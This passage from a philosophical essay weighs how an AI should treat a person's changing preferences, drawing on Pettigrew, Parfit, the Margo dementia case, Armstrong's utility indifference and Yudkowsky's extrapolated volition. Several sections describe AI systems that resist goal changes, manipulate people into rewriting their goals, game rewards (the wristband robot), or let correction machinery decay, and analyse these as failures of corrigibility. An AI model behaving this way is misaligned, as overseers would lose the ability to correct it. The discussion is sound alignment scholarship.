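The two views can therefore use the same arithmetic and the same ratings from Mara's table but differ on whether Mara or a rule sets the weight. If her λ is 0.25 and the rule makes w 0.75, the quiet life wins by 8 to 2 on the present-preference view, and the public life wins by 6 to 4 on the all-times view.

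A builder who treats all times equally to avoid imposing anything must still choose whether to give the same weight to each row of the table or to each year of Mara's life. Suppose she will keep her present values for ten years and then hold the new ones for thirty. She gets the quiet life if rows are weighted equally, but the public one if years are, because w is then 0.75. Weighting years seems less arbitrary, since anyone could add rows to the table by asking Mara more often.

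Pettigrew allows unequal weights. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who has applied the theory to AI, quotes a passage in which Pettigrew suggests giving a self more weight the closer its values are to those of the current self. Mara's values will nearly reverse, so her later self might get a weight of only 0.3, and the quiet life would win by 7.6 to 2.4. Sidgwick's principle does not clearly forbid this, because the discount is for a difference in values rather than in date. But the discount favours whichever self is choosing. If Mara applied the same rule in ten years, she would give her earlier self 0.3, and the public life would win by 5.6 to 4.4. A builder who wanted an answer that did not depend on when the AI asked would need a different rule.

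### Counting the later self twice

Like the deference formula, the average works only if Mara's present ratings leave out her concern for her later self. Pettigrew considers an objection, which he credits to Sarah Moss, that a person's present utilities already include whatever weight they want to give their other selves. If so, there is nothing left to average. Pettigrew accepts this for anyone who thinks utilities merely represent a person's overall preferences. But he thinks values are real states of mind that change over a life, so he distinguishes what someone values at a particular time from the utilities they should use to decide, which combine their values from different times.

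An AI that learns from what people say and do may find it hard to separate their present ratings from their ratings with everything considered. Suppose Mara's λ is 0.5, and the AI asks her to rate the two lives with everything considered. She gives the quiet life 6 and the public one 4. The AI treats these as her present ratings and averages them equally with her later ratings of 2 and 8. The quiet life now scores 4 and the public life 6.

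The builder meant to give the later self half the weight, but the later self ends up with three quarters. Half comes from the average, and another quarter comes from the present self, who had already given the later self half of her own share. In general, the later self gets w + (1 − w)λ. The AI chooses the public life, although either Mara's deference or the builder's equal weights alone would have favoured the quiet life by 6 to 4.

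If the AI knows λ, it can correct the mistake by subtracting Mara's concern for her later self before taking the average. For the quiet life this gives (6 − 0.5 × 2) / 0.5 = 10, her original rating. Without a reliable figure for λ, the AI can only ask her to rate the lives by her present values alone, which many people would find strange.

Someone might deny that there is any mistake. If a friend's concern for the later Mara can add to the case for the public life, perhaps Mara's own present concern should too. A builder could consistently count both, but could not then claim to treat the two Maras equally, because the more generous Mara felt towards her later self, the less influence her present self would have.

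### Putting two selves on one scale

So far, Mara's 10 today and her 8 in ten years have been assumed to be on the same scale. Pettigrew starts from a standard method that uses gambles to measure how strongly one person prefers things. Mara's worst outcome is assigned 0 and her best 10. If she is indifferent between a middling life for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling life gets 7. The method works for each self separately, but the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary. Pettigrew compares averaging such ratings across selves to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

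One familiar way to compare selves is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If the quiet and public lives were the only outcomes, Mara would score the quiet life 1 and the public life 0 today, and the reverse in ten years. Weighting the two selves equally would then produce a tie, because the scores don't reflect that her present preference is stronger. Pettigrew thinks that none of the standard methods for comparing different people will work for different selves, but that something closely related will.

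People's feelings and behavior outside the gambles also give evidence of how strong their desires are. Pettigrew points out that stronger desires cause stronger hopes and disappointments, and make people willing to take greater risks. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi's example of someone who risks their life to escape a despotic government that has barred them from higher education, and who evidently wants that education very much. An AI could look for similar evidence about Mara at both dates, though it has to choose before the later evidence exists.

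Rankings alone are not enough to compare lives. Suppose one life is better for someone than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. Bykvist shows that this rule can produce a cycle. Take someone who could become a teacher, a farmer or a pilot. As a teacher, she would rank pilot first, teacher second and farmer third; as a farmer, teacher first, farmer second and pilot third; and as a pilot, farmer first, pilot second and teacher third. Teaching is then better for her than farming, farming better than flying, and flying better than teaching, even though her preferences are orderly in each life.

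### When the choice decides which self will exist

Mara's values will change whatever the AI does. Pettigrew's main example, Aneri, has more control over hers. She must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work would give her little autonomy, which would frustrate her now, but the job would probably lead her to value conformity more.

| | Police | Conservation |
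|---|---|---|
| Aneri's rating now | 3 | 5 |
| Her later rating if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Her later rating if she chooses conservation | 3 | 5 |

Pettigrew judges each of Aneri's possible careers only by the selves who will exist if she chooses it. If we leave out her past and give her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α, the police career scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation career scores 5. She should therefore join the police if α is less than 5/7. With equal weights, the police career scores 6.5. The poor opinion of conservation work that Aneri would have as a police officer doesn't count against conservation, because that self will never exist if she chooses it.

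Bykvist (2006) argues in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that that opinion should be left out because how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant. His companion paper on well-being gives the example of someone who would hate both of two lives if she led the first (−20 each) and love both if she led the second (+20 each). Averaging over both possible selves gives each life 0, although she would be miserable in the first and delighted in the second. Bykvist instead compares how she would feel about each life if she led it, which gives −20 for the first and +20 for the second.

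If we compared only Aneri's later selves in this way, the police career would win by 10 to 5, and her present reluctance could not change the result. Bykvist doesn't have to accept this result, because his solution leaves aside conflicts between earlier and later wants. Pettigrew includes the present self in the calculation so that Aneri can refuse a change that would take her too far from what she cares about now. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would accept any change in your values to get more of what you would then want.

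The difference also matters when people will regret whatever they choose. Pettigrew's Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards so that the book no longer met them, and she would regret having written it. If she doesn't write it, she will regret that instead. Suppose she now rates having written it at 6 and not having written it at 3, and that writing it would lower her rating of the book to 1 but her ratings would otherwise stay the same. If her present and later ratings count equally, writing scores (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 and not writing scores 3, so she should write. If only her later ratings count, writing scores 1 and not writing scores 3, so she should not.

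Pettigrew shows that when someone is less certain than Aneri about how her values will develop, describing the same options in more detail can reverse how his rule ranks them. He proposes describing each outcome so fully that no past, present or possible future self would rate it differently on hearing more. An AI following this advice would have to predict which details Mara will come to care about as well as how much she will care.

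### An AI whose own goals can change

Goldstein applies the theory to an AI's own goals instead of the preferences of the people it serves. He wants an AI that is corrigible, meaning that it lets people change its goals. An AI might get one unit of utility for each paperclip, having made 500 so far and with 500 more to come if nobody interferes. Its builders offer to replace this goal with one that gives ten units for each staple, and it would then make 500 staples. Under its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 units and switching is worth 500, so the AI has a reason to resist.

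Now suppose the AI averages its present and future utilities equally. If it keeps its goal, both are 1,000, so the average is 1,000. If it switches, the outcome is worth 500 by its present goal, for the existing paperclips, and 5,000 by its future goal, for the staples. The average is 2,750, so the AI accepts the change.

It accepts because the new goal assigns such a high value to each staple. If each staple were worth only one unit, switching would average 500 units and the AI would refuse. Goldstein recognises that this creates a new problem, because an AI that can gain by adopting a goal with higher values has a reason to rewrite its own goal, or to manipulate people into rewriting it. One of his suggestions is to use Pettigrew's idea and give less weight to utility functions very different from the present one. Another is to penalise actions that take a lot of effort.

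In this example, the weighting would have to be delicate. If each staple is worth k units and the future goal has weight w, switching scores 500(1 − w) + 500kw. This beats the 1,000 for keeping the current goal only if w(k − 1) is greater than 1. With k at 10, the AI is indifferent when w is 1/9. But if it could have made 1,000 more paperclips instead of 500, the indifference point would be 2/9, even though the two goals would be no more alike. A weight that depended only on how similar the goals were could not make the AI indifferent in both cases. The builder would have to adjust the weight for each decision, or accept that the AI will sometimes resist a change of goal and sometimes seek one.

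### Brandt's objection and the wishes people no longer have

Richard Brandt once defended the theory that people's lives go well when they get what they want, but came to think that changing desires made it unworkable. He imagined a six-year-old who decides he wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody planning for the boy's lifetime good would think they had to take this wish into account. But suppose he keeps it, at strength 2, until he is forty-nine, and then comes to dread the ride at strength 10. If we add up the strength of his preferences year by year, the ride has 86 points in its favour and 10 against, so he would have to go.

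Counting only present desires doesn't solve Brandt's problem. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives the example of someone who wants pushpin, a simple game, today but will want poetry from tomorrow for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently would not be good for him. Heathwood replies to Brandt by counting a desire only when the person gets what he wants while he wants it. On this view, the fifty-year-old should not be put on the roller-coaster, and the other man should get poetry.

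This view has the same difficulty with Chinara's novel as the moment-by-moment rule. *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) also considers the charge that desire theories misjudge how fleeting and long-standing desires affect well-being. Heathwood admits it is unclear whether a present desire about the future can be satisfied "at the same time", and Mara's desire for a quiet life in ten years is one such desire.

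Heathwood prefers a theory that people benefit when they want something and believe they have it or will get it. A man might always have wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party but start wanting easy listening shortly before it. On this theory, he benefits from years of believing he will hear rock and roll and then from hearing easy listening on the day. This may be a good account of what makes his life pleasant, but it would be a dangerous objective for an AI, which could score well by telling Mara for ten years that a quiet life was on its way and then giving her the public one.

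I think Brandt's objection shows less than he thought. A weighted average always yields a total, so changing desires do not make the total incoherent. The roller-coaster case is a problem for one particular set of weights, which counts desires from every year equally, including past years.

The simplest repair is to give past desires no weight. Heathwood allows them only an indirect role, as evidence of what someone wants now or will want later. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, raises a puzzle that supports Heathwood. In January 2010, a man wants to climb Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, but he has to make the climb anyway. If satisfying the old desire benefits him, it is hard to say when, because he no longer has the desire by the time he climbs.

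Still, a defender of temporal neutrality needs a reason to treat the past differently from the future. Suppose that at eighteen Mara rated the quiet life 0 and the public life 6. If the AI gives equal weight to her ratings at eighteen, today and in ten years, the quiet life averages 4 and the public life about 4.7, so the public life wins only because of her ratings at eighteen. Ignoring past ratings avoids this, but in ten years today's ratings will be past ratings too. An AI that gave equal weight to her ratings today and in ten years would choose the quiet life today by 6 to 4. If it could wait until the new life was about to start, it would ignore today's ratings and choose the public life by 8 to 2.

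Bykvist, following Parfit, notes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person wants something later only if they still want it then. The boy's wish for a roller-coaster ride is presumably like this, so once he has lost it there is nothing left to satisfy. Ideals are not conditional in this way. Someone who now wants to be honest in later life wants it even for a future in which they have stopped caring about honesty. Similarly, Pettigrew's Fernando wants a tenth of his pension to go to charity after he retires, even though he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he can make a binding promise now that it will go to charity.

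An AI could count only those past desires that were unconditional in this sense. That would spare the fifty-year-old his ride and still respect deathbed wishes, which hardly depend on the person being alive to hold them. But it would also give lasting influence to the most dogmatic of a person's past selves. A young man who joins a sect may want never to leave it, whatever he later comes to think. His desire is unconditional, yet at forty he may be very glad to be out.

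## The view that the AI should follow preferences as they change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to ask whether the assistant should keep to Alice's original preference or respect the autonomy of "current Alice". On the tracking view, it should order the food, because the AI should serve what people want at the time, and Alice's old instruction lapses when she withdraws it.

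### The case from autonomy

The reasoning behind this view, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is that only the current self's evaluation should matter for each moment, because the current self is the one living through it. The Alice who orders the burger, for example, is the one who will eat it. People also expect to be able to change their minds without asking their past selves for permission. A patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday, and a surgeon who operated anyway, relying on Monday's consent, would be committing assault.

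The best argument for following present preferences also supports this view. That argument was that Mara has authority over her own life and is there to say what she wants. If it is good today, it will be just as good in ten years, and an AI that follows her preferences as they change can respect her authority both times.

Alice's case may not involve a change of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes self-destructive addictive behaviour among the cases where choices that each look reasonable add up to a bad result, and fast food can work the same way. If Alice still cares more about her health than about burgers when she stops to think, her order conflicts with something she wants now, and the assistant could question it without siding with her past self. If she has decided that she would rather eat what she likes and accept the risk, only her past self would object. The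 assistant can't tell which is true from the order alone, so it would be sensible to ask her.

Carroll and colleagues express the tracking view as a formula, which they call the real-time reward:

U = R(θ₀, step 0) + R(θ₁, step 1) + … + R(θₜ, step t)

Here θₜ is the person's state of mind at time t, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and R is the score that someone in that state gives to what happens at that step. This is the moment-by-moment rule that Pettigrew criticised. Under this rule, Mara's AI plans by her later ratings and chooses the public life. The rule can also give an AI an influence incentive.

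An AI could also follow preferences by serving today's wishes until they change and then serving the new ones. When it can act on each wish as it arises, the two approaches give much the same result. But Mara's AI has to choose ten years early, and if it went by today's wishes, it would choose the quiet life by 10 to 0. So a builder who wants the AI to follow people's preferences still has to say which preferences it should plan by.

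### The 2010 proposal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the "simple hack" on LessWrong, in which the AI follows today's wishes and gets no credit for changing them. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, he also included a large penalty for deaths.

Suppose the tribe in his example rates its present life at 6 and industrial life at 4, but would rate industrial life at 9 after getting used to it. The AI compares 6 with 4 and leaves the tribe alone. It doesn't count the 9, because the tribe would give that rating only if the AI industrialised it. If the tribe already rated industrial life at 7, the AI would industrialise it and then follow its members' preferences as they changed.

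The commenter arbimote asked what would happen if the AI could save someone's life by freezing them. A frozen person has no current utility function, so the AI could then ignore them completely. More generally, satisfying people's wishes may unavoidably change what they want, in ways too complicated for them to foresee or for the AI to explain. For example, the tribe may agree to a road without knowing how it will change them.

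Armstrong conceded defeat in his reply to arbimote, though he said that an earlier version, for machines that answer one question and then stop, had worked reasonably well. That version is easier to arrange because such a machine makes no later decisions under a different set of wishes. He also regretted bringing up deaths, because the subject needed separate treatment. Another commenter, Justin Shovelain, then raised the self-rewriting argument against him, and Armstrong admitted that he had been counting on the comments to refine the idea.

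### Making the AI indifferent to the change

Armstrong later published a design that deals with Shovelain's objection. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that maximises one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to maximise another, v. For an AI that serves people's changing preferences, u would be what they want today and v what they will want later. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility function becomes

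U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

E means expected value, u→v is the event that the signal gets through, and u→u is the event that the signal is blocked and the agent keeps u permanently. C is a constant left over from earlier changes. Armstrong imagines a random process that nearly always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. This lets the agent estimate, without holding a false belief, what would happen if the signal were blocked.

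The formula subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new goal and adds what it would have expected under the old one if the change had failed. Both terms are fixed once the change has happened, so from then on the agent simply maximises v.

In the earlier forest example, the AI scores 10 by today's ratings if it rewrites itself to keep the forest, and 0 if it lets its goal change and builds the houses that later people will rate at 9. With compensation, letting its goal change scores 9 − 9 + 10 = 10, so it has nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Armstrong also proves that the AI is indifferent to which new goal it receives, as long as the choice makes no difference to u. It therefore has no reason to steer people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

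Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate the idea with a robot at a concert, whose job is first to give wristbands to people old enough to drink and later to serve drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Even with the occasional penalty for giving one to a teenager, its expected reward per customer is 0.99, against about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. If the robot is compensated when it changes jobs, it no longer gains from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. An AI that gave people wants that are easy to satisfy would be acting like the uncompensated robot.

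This design has a drawback when the AI has to act before preferences change. The formula gives 2 − 2 + 10 = 10 for Mara's quiet life and 8 − 8 + 0 = 0 for the public life. Her later ratings cancel out, so the AI makes the same choice it would make without them.

Suppose the AI could keep both lives available until year ten, but doing so would lower the result by one point on today's ratings. It plans as if it would always have today's goal, so it expects to pick the quiet life even if it waits. It therefore rates waiting at 9 and deciding now at 10, and decides now. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and he says that indifference requires this. But the purpose of following Mara's preferences was to let her later self decide about her later life, and this AI would give up that choice for one point.

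Indifference also gives the AI no reason to maintain its means of learning about new preferences. It wouldn't sabotage a yearly survey of what people want, but it wouldn't repair one either, and it might take the equipment apart if it needed the materials. Armstrong also worries that the agent could build other agents without the updating machinery. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the compensation is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would expect to lose nothing. They suggest leaving a very small part of the new reward uncancelled, which should make the arrangement more stable, and hope that later research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

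*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the general difficulty in designing an agent to be indifferent to something. A designer can always achieve this, in the extreme case by deleting everything that gives the agent a goal, but an agent without a goal is useless. The designer has to leave in enough of the goal for the agent to be useful.

### An AI that keeps learning

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them mainly from how people behave. Russell and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share the goal of the person doing well, but only the person knows what that involves. The robot therefore has reason to ask questions and watch what the person does. It also has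 reason to let the person switch it off, because the person trying to do so is evidence that it has got something wrong.

This should make the AI much more willing to listen when Alice withdraws her instruction. But the basic assistance game assumes that the person has one fixed set of preferences, which the AI gradually learns. Suppose Mara's AI starts with even odds on whether she prefers a quiet life or a public one, and each year of her behaviour favours one answer by four to one. After ten years of quiet living, the odds that she prefers a quiet life are about a million to one. If she then changes and starts seeking out public life, the AI will need another ten years to get back to even odds, because it treats her new behaviour as misleading evidence about an unchanged preference.

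A builder can fix that by telling the AI that preferences drift, so that it gives recent behaviour more weight. It would then follow Mara's changing preferences fairly closely. But it would still have to decide what to do ten years in advance, and more learning doesn't help with that, because in the example the AI already knows every number in her table. How to decide for someone whose preferences change is one of the open questions Russell lists for his approach.

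Armstrong illustrates the difference between learning values and following changing ones with an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths. It gives each answer a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it judges its later actions by its current, divided values, asking is worth 1 on average, because it is equally likely to end up baking one cake (worth 0.5) or causing three deaths (worth 1.5). Not asking is worth 1.5, because it will cause three deaths, so it doesn't ask.

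If the agent judges each outcome by whichever value turns out to be correct there, asking the programmers is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so it will ask. But if it has worked out that they will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it prefers not to hear the answer. To fix this, Armstrong proposes a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. An agent that already knows what it will learn about its values should hold those values now, just as someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of something should already believe it. He says it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

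The rule makes sense for a learner, but it would be a mistake to apply it to Mara. Her AI knows that she will favour the public life in ten years, but she wants the quiet one now, and nothing she finds out later will show that she was wrong. If the change were a discovery about what she had wanted all along, the AI should start planning for a public life today. Because it isn't, an AI that planned this way would serve the Mara of ten years' time throughout, instead of following her preferences as they change.

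Russell has also asked whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to become someone who prefers B, a question quoted in the review *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*. Such a choice can sometimes make sense. For example, Alice might wish she liked burgers less and ask her assistant to help her change that. Her instruction to refuse future orders was a cruder attempt to do this.

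### Holding people to what they once wanted

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders the men to ignore him if he begs to be released. Few people think the crew wrong him by refusing. He wants to live before he hears the song and will want to again when it fades, so the crew disobey a wish that lasts a few minutes to serve one he holds for the rest of his life. If Alice's order comes from a craving that will pass by morning, her assistant is in much the same position.

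Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of the man who is left as only a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

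Someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly feel that her husband cannot release her, because she made the promise to the young man she married, who is no longer there. On the tracking view she should consent, because her husband has simply become more conservative, as people do. Nobody has drugged or deceived him, and he will not later change back and thank her for refusing.

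Many readers think the wife is right to refuse, but I suspect that is largely because of the peasants. They are poor, they may be counting on the land, and giving it to them may be fair whatever the nobleman thinks. Suppose he had instead made his wife promise never to let him give up the violin, and he then came to hate practising. She would seem cruel if she made him continue. Carroll and colleagues adapt a similar case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he will dislike the life once he has it. An AI that served only his original ambition would talk him into writing poetry and then keep him writing indefinitely, even though he scored every further step at −10.

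The young nobleman's claim about identity doesn't help him as much as he thinks either. If the middle-aged man is a different person, then the young man is long dead and never owned the estate, and it is hard to see why he should decide what happens to it. If they are the same man, he can change his mind. The wife's promise is a better reason for her to refuse, but it binds her because she made it, and a builder still has to decide whether an AI should make such promises.

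There are good reasons to let people make some binding commitments. Without them, people lose a way to resist temptation, such as when they are trying to stop smoking. The AI could accept instructions that take time to undo but aren't permanent. Alice could say that her ban on fast food ends only if she asks to lift it on three separate days. A craving would rarely last that long, but a real change of mind would. Even if she changed her mind and couldn't lift the ban for a month, she would miss only a month of burgers, whereas the nobleman would lose his estate for good under his document.

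### When the later self has dementia

The longest argument about whether an earlier self may overrule a later one concerns advance directives, which state how people want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Much of it is about Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student described in 1991 as one of the happiest people he had known. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she kept painting much the same picture. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that she had signed a directive years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. She might then catch pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

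Dworkin argued that respecting Margo's autonomy means withholding the treatment. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what the person believes makes their life as a whole good or bad. He thought people value autonomy because it lets them shape their lives according to a coherent character. Margo can no longer do that, so her present wishes don't have the authority of her earlier ones. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but held that treatment would still violate her autonomy.

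The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them. The Margo who will die is contented and no longer cares about the story of her life. Dresser doubted that even healthy people all care about that story, since many take life a day at a time. She also noted that people who sign directives often know little about what dementia will be like for them. Once they can no longer understand the form they signed, they can't talk it over with a doctor and reconsider, as a healthy patient who refuses treatment can.

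In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's assumption that people need a grasp of their whole lives to exercise autonomy. Many patients in the earlier and middle stages of Alzheimer's can't plan or remember much but still value things. They think it would be a mistake to stop caring about what they value, and their self-respect depends on living up to those values. A woman who has forgotten most of her career may still care very much about being useful to other people. Jaworska thought others should help such patients act on their remaining values by working out the practical steps that the patients can no longer manage. An AI assistant does much the same for people without dementia, so the tracking view can apply to many people with dementia too.

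Dutch courts had to decide what to do with a directive when the patient could no longer say clearly what she wanted. A 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than a life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home in 2016, she sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times said things weren't bad enough yet. Her doctor judged that she was suffering unbearably, consulted her family and two independent doctors, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman started to get up while the doctor was giving her the lethal drug, and her relatives held her while the doctor finished.

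A court in The Hague cleared the doctor of any crime in 2019, although a disciplinary tribunal had issued a warning. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the criminal court's decision stand and set aside the tribunal's. It held that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia that a patient made before advanced dementia left them unable to express a will, if the request covers that situation. The law's other conditions must also be met, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may interpret unclear wording according to what the patient evidently meant, but must consider whether anything the patient now says or does shows that the request no longer applies.

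Later that year, the committees that review euthanasia in the Netherlands changed their guidance. Doctors need not agree on a time and method with a patient who cannot understand the conversation, and they may give a sedative beforehand if there are signs that the patient may become agitated. Euthanasia of such patients has remained rare. In the first years after the ruling, doctors reported a handful of cases a year, compared with a few hundred a year among people whose dementia was mild enough to make the request themselves.

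The ruling gives the earlier self less power than Dworkin would. An old request allows a doctor to end a patient's present suffering, but it does not by itself justify killing someone who is content. Margo is happy, so she could not be euthanized under the ruling, whatever she had signed. A patient's resistance may also count, even though she can no longer explain it.

### How far dementia resembles an ordinary change of mind

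Margo and Alice each wanted something for their future that they no longer want when the time comes. In both cases the earlier self had less experience of the later life than the later self has, and the later self bears the consequences, which may include death. Dresser points out that people sign directives without knowing what dementia will be like. A twenty-year-old nobleman making rules for himself at fifty likewise doesn't know what being fifty will be like.

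Unlike Margo, Alice can understand her old instruction, remember why she gave it, and reject it. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo's inability to do this. He held that her earlier decision stays in force because nobody capable of autonomy has replaced it, and he accepted that a competent person's new decision replaces the old one. His theory therefore supports the middle-aged nobleman against the young one, at least where only the nobleman's own life is concerned. It does not support an AI that would hold Mara to what she wants today after she comes to want something else.

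Cases of dementia give builders one reason to depart from the tracking view. If Mara had a stroke that left her unable to understand the choice between a quiet and a public life, her last clear wish might be a better guide than what she said that morning. The AI would then need a test of capacity. Courts usually ask whether a person can understand and weigh the relevant information, regardless of what they choose. If the AI instead took a surprising choice as evidence of incapacity, it could refuse Alice her burger because it believed the real Alice would never have ordered it.

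## The view that only some changes of preference count

If an AI refuses Alice her burger because the "real" Alice would never have ordered it, the AI is treating her latest wish as if it doesn't count. On the filtering view, an AI should sometimes do this, as long as its builder can say what standard it applies. If the change that produced a later preference fails that standard, the AI may set the preference aside, however strongly the person now holds it.

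The standard can apply to the result of a change or to the process behind it. Under a result test, a new preference counts if the person would have it if they knew more and had reflected for longer. Under a process test, whether it counts depends on how they came to have it, for example whether somebody manipulated them.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a result test as the starting goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, is to take box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him.

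The AI would do for humankind what a helpful friend does for Fred. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The condition about being the people we wished we were matters when, for example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but the AI can see that his real motive is hatred. It can also see that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating anyone. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the plan is not part of his volition. "Grown up further together" means that the AI should predict how people would influence one another, instead of considering each person in isolation.

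Yudkowsky names three ways such predictions can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when they would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Bykvist's person who would regret marrying but would also regret staying single is muddled in this sense. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to the person as they are now, and it ranges from predictions they would readily agree with to ones they would find incomprehensible.

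In this scheme, a prediction about what we will want in the distant future is a stronger reason to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He also thinks ordinary people should be much more cautious than the AI. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should let him have his way.

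The proposal is meant to allow for moral growth. Yudkowsky notes that black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus until recently, and asks which of today's normal practices will look as bad to later generations. Under the proposal, the AI should change a rule now if people would predictably come to abhor it. He considers letting the programmers inspect the predicted outcome before they commit to it, but asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown the America of 2000. He leaves open whether the AI needs a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who looks at the outcome and answers only yes or no.

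Disagreement between people is harder to handle. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky expects many disputes to shrink once people know the facts and shed impulses they would rather not have. He also expects that goodwill will add up across people and hatred will not, because two groups that hate each other want opposite things. If people still disagree, the AI must not force an answer, and should stop or call a programmer. But he concedes that the outcome could be terrible. If only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about fairness, the rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He won't write in a rule against this, because he thinks programmers who did so would be taking over the world. They could still switch the AI off.

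### The ancient Greeks and their AI

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on a website about AI alignment, uses the ancient Greeks to argue for this approach. Suppose they had to program a very powerful AI. If they gave it their own values directly, it might keep arranging glorious deaths in battle forever. They couldn't just tell it to do what is right, because they would have to turn "right" into a question it could compute. But they might notice that people sometimes change their minds and that they could be mistaken themselves. They could then ask the AI what they would value if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better.

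On this view, the AI would disregard any of the Greeks' values that rested on a mistake. A man who admires death in battle because he expects the gods to reward it may stop once he learns that they won't. But another man may know what a spear does to a body and still find such a death beautiful. It is hard to say what further fact would change his mind, so the AI might conclude that some Greeks would still want their battles.

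### How a preference came about

The philosopher Jon Elster wrote the standard work on process tests, *Sour Grapes* (1983). Its title refers to the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if someone stops wanting a thing because it is out of reach, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. To tell adaptation from learning, he suggested checking whether the preference reverses when the options change back, as adaptive preferences tend to do.

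Elster's idea casts doubt on present preferences as well as later ones. Suppose Mara wants a quiet life today only because public posts have always been closed to women. If the posts open in ten years and she then wants a public life, her later preference may be the healthier one. A builder who checks how her later preferences formed, but not how today's did, favours today's without giving a reason.

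Better information does not always remove an adaptive preference, since the fox who stops wanting grapes he can't reach may already know everything about them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that an AI could often serve what people would want if they were better informed. But they point out that people also change through drift, through an act of will, or by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and such changes need not leave people better informed or more rational. An AI would have to tell which of these changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about that.

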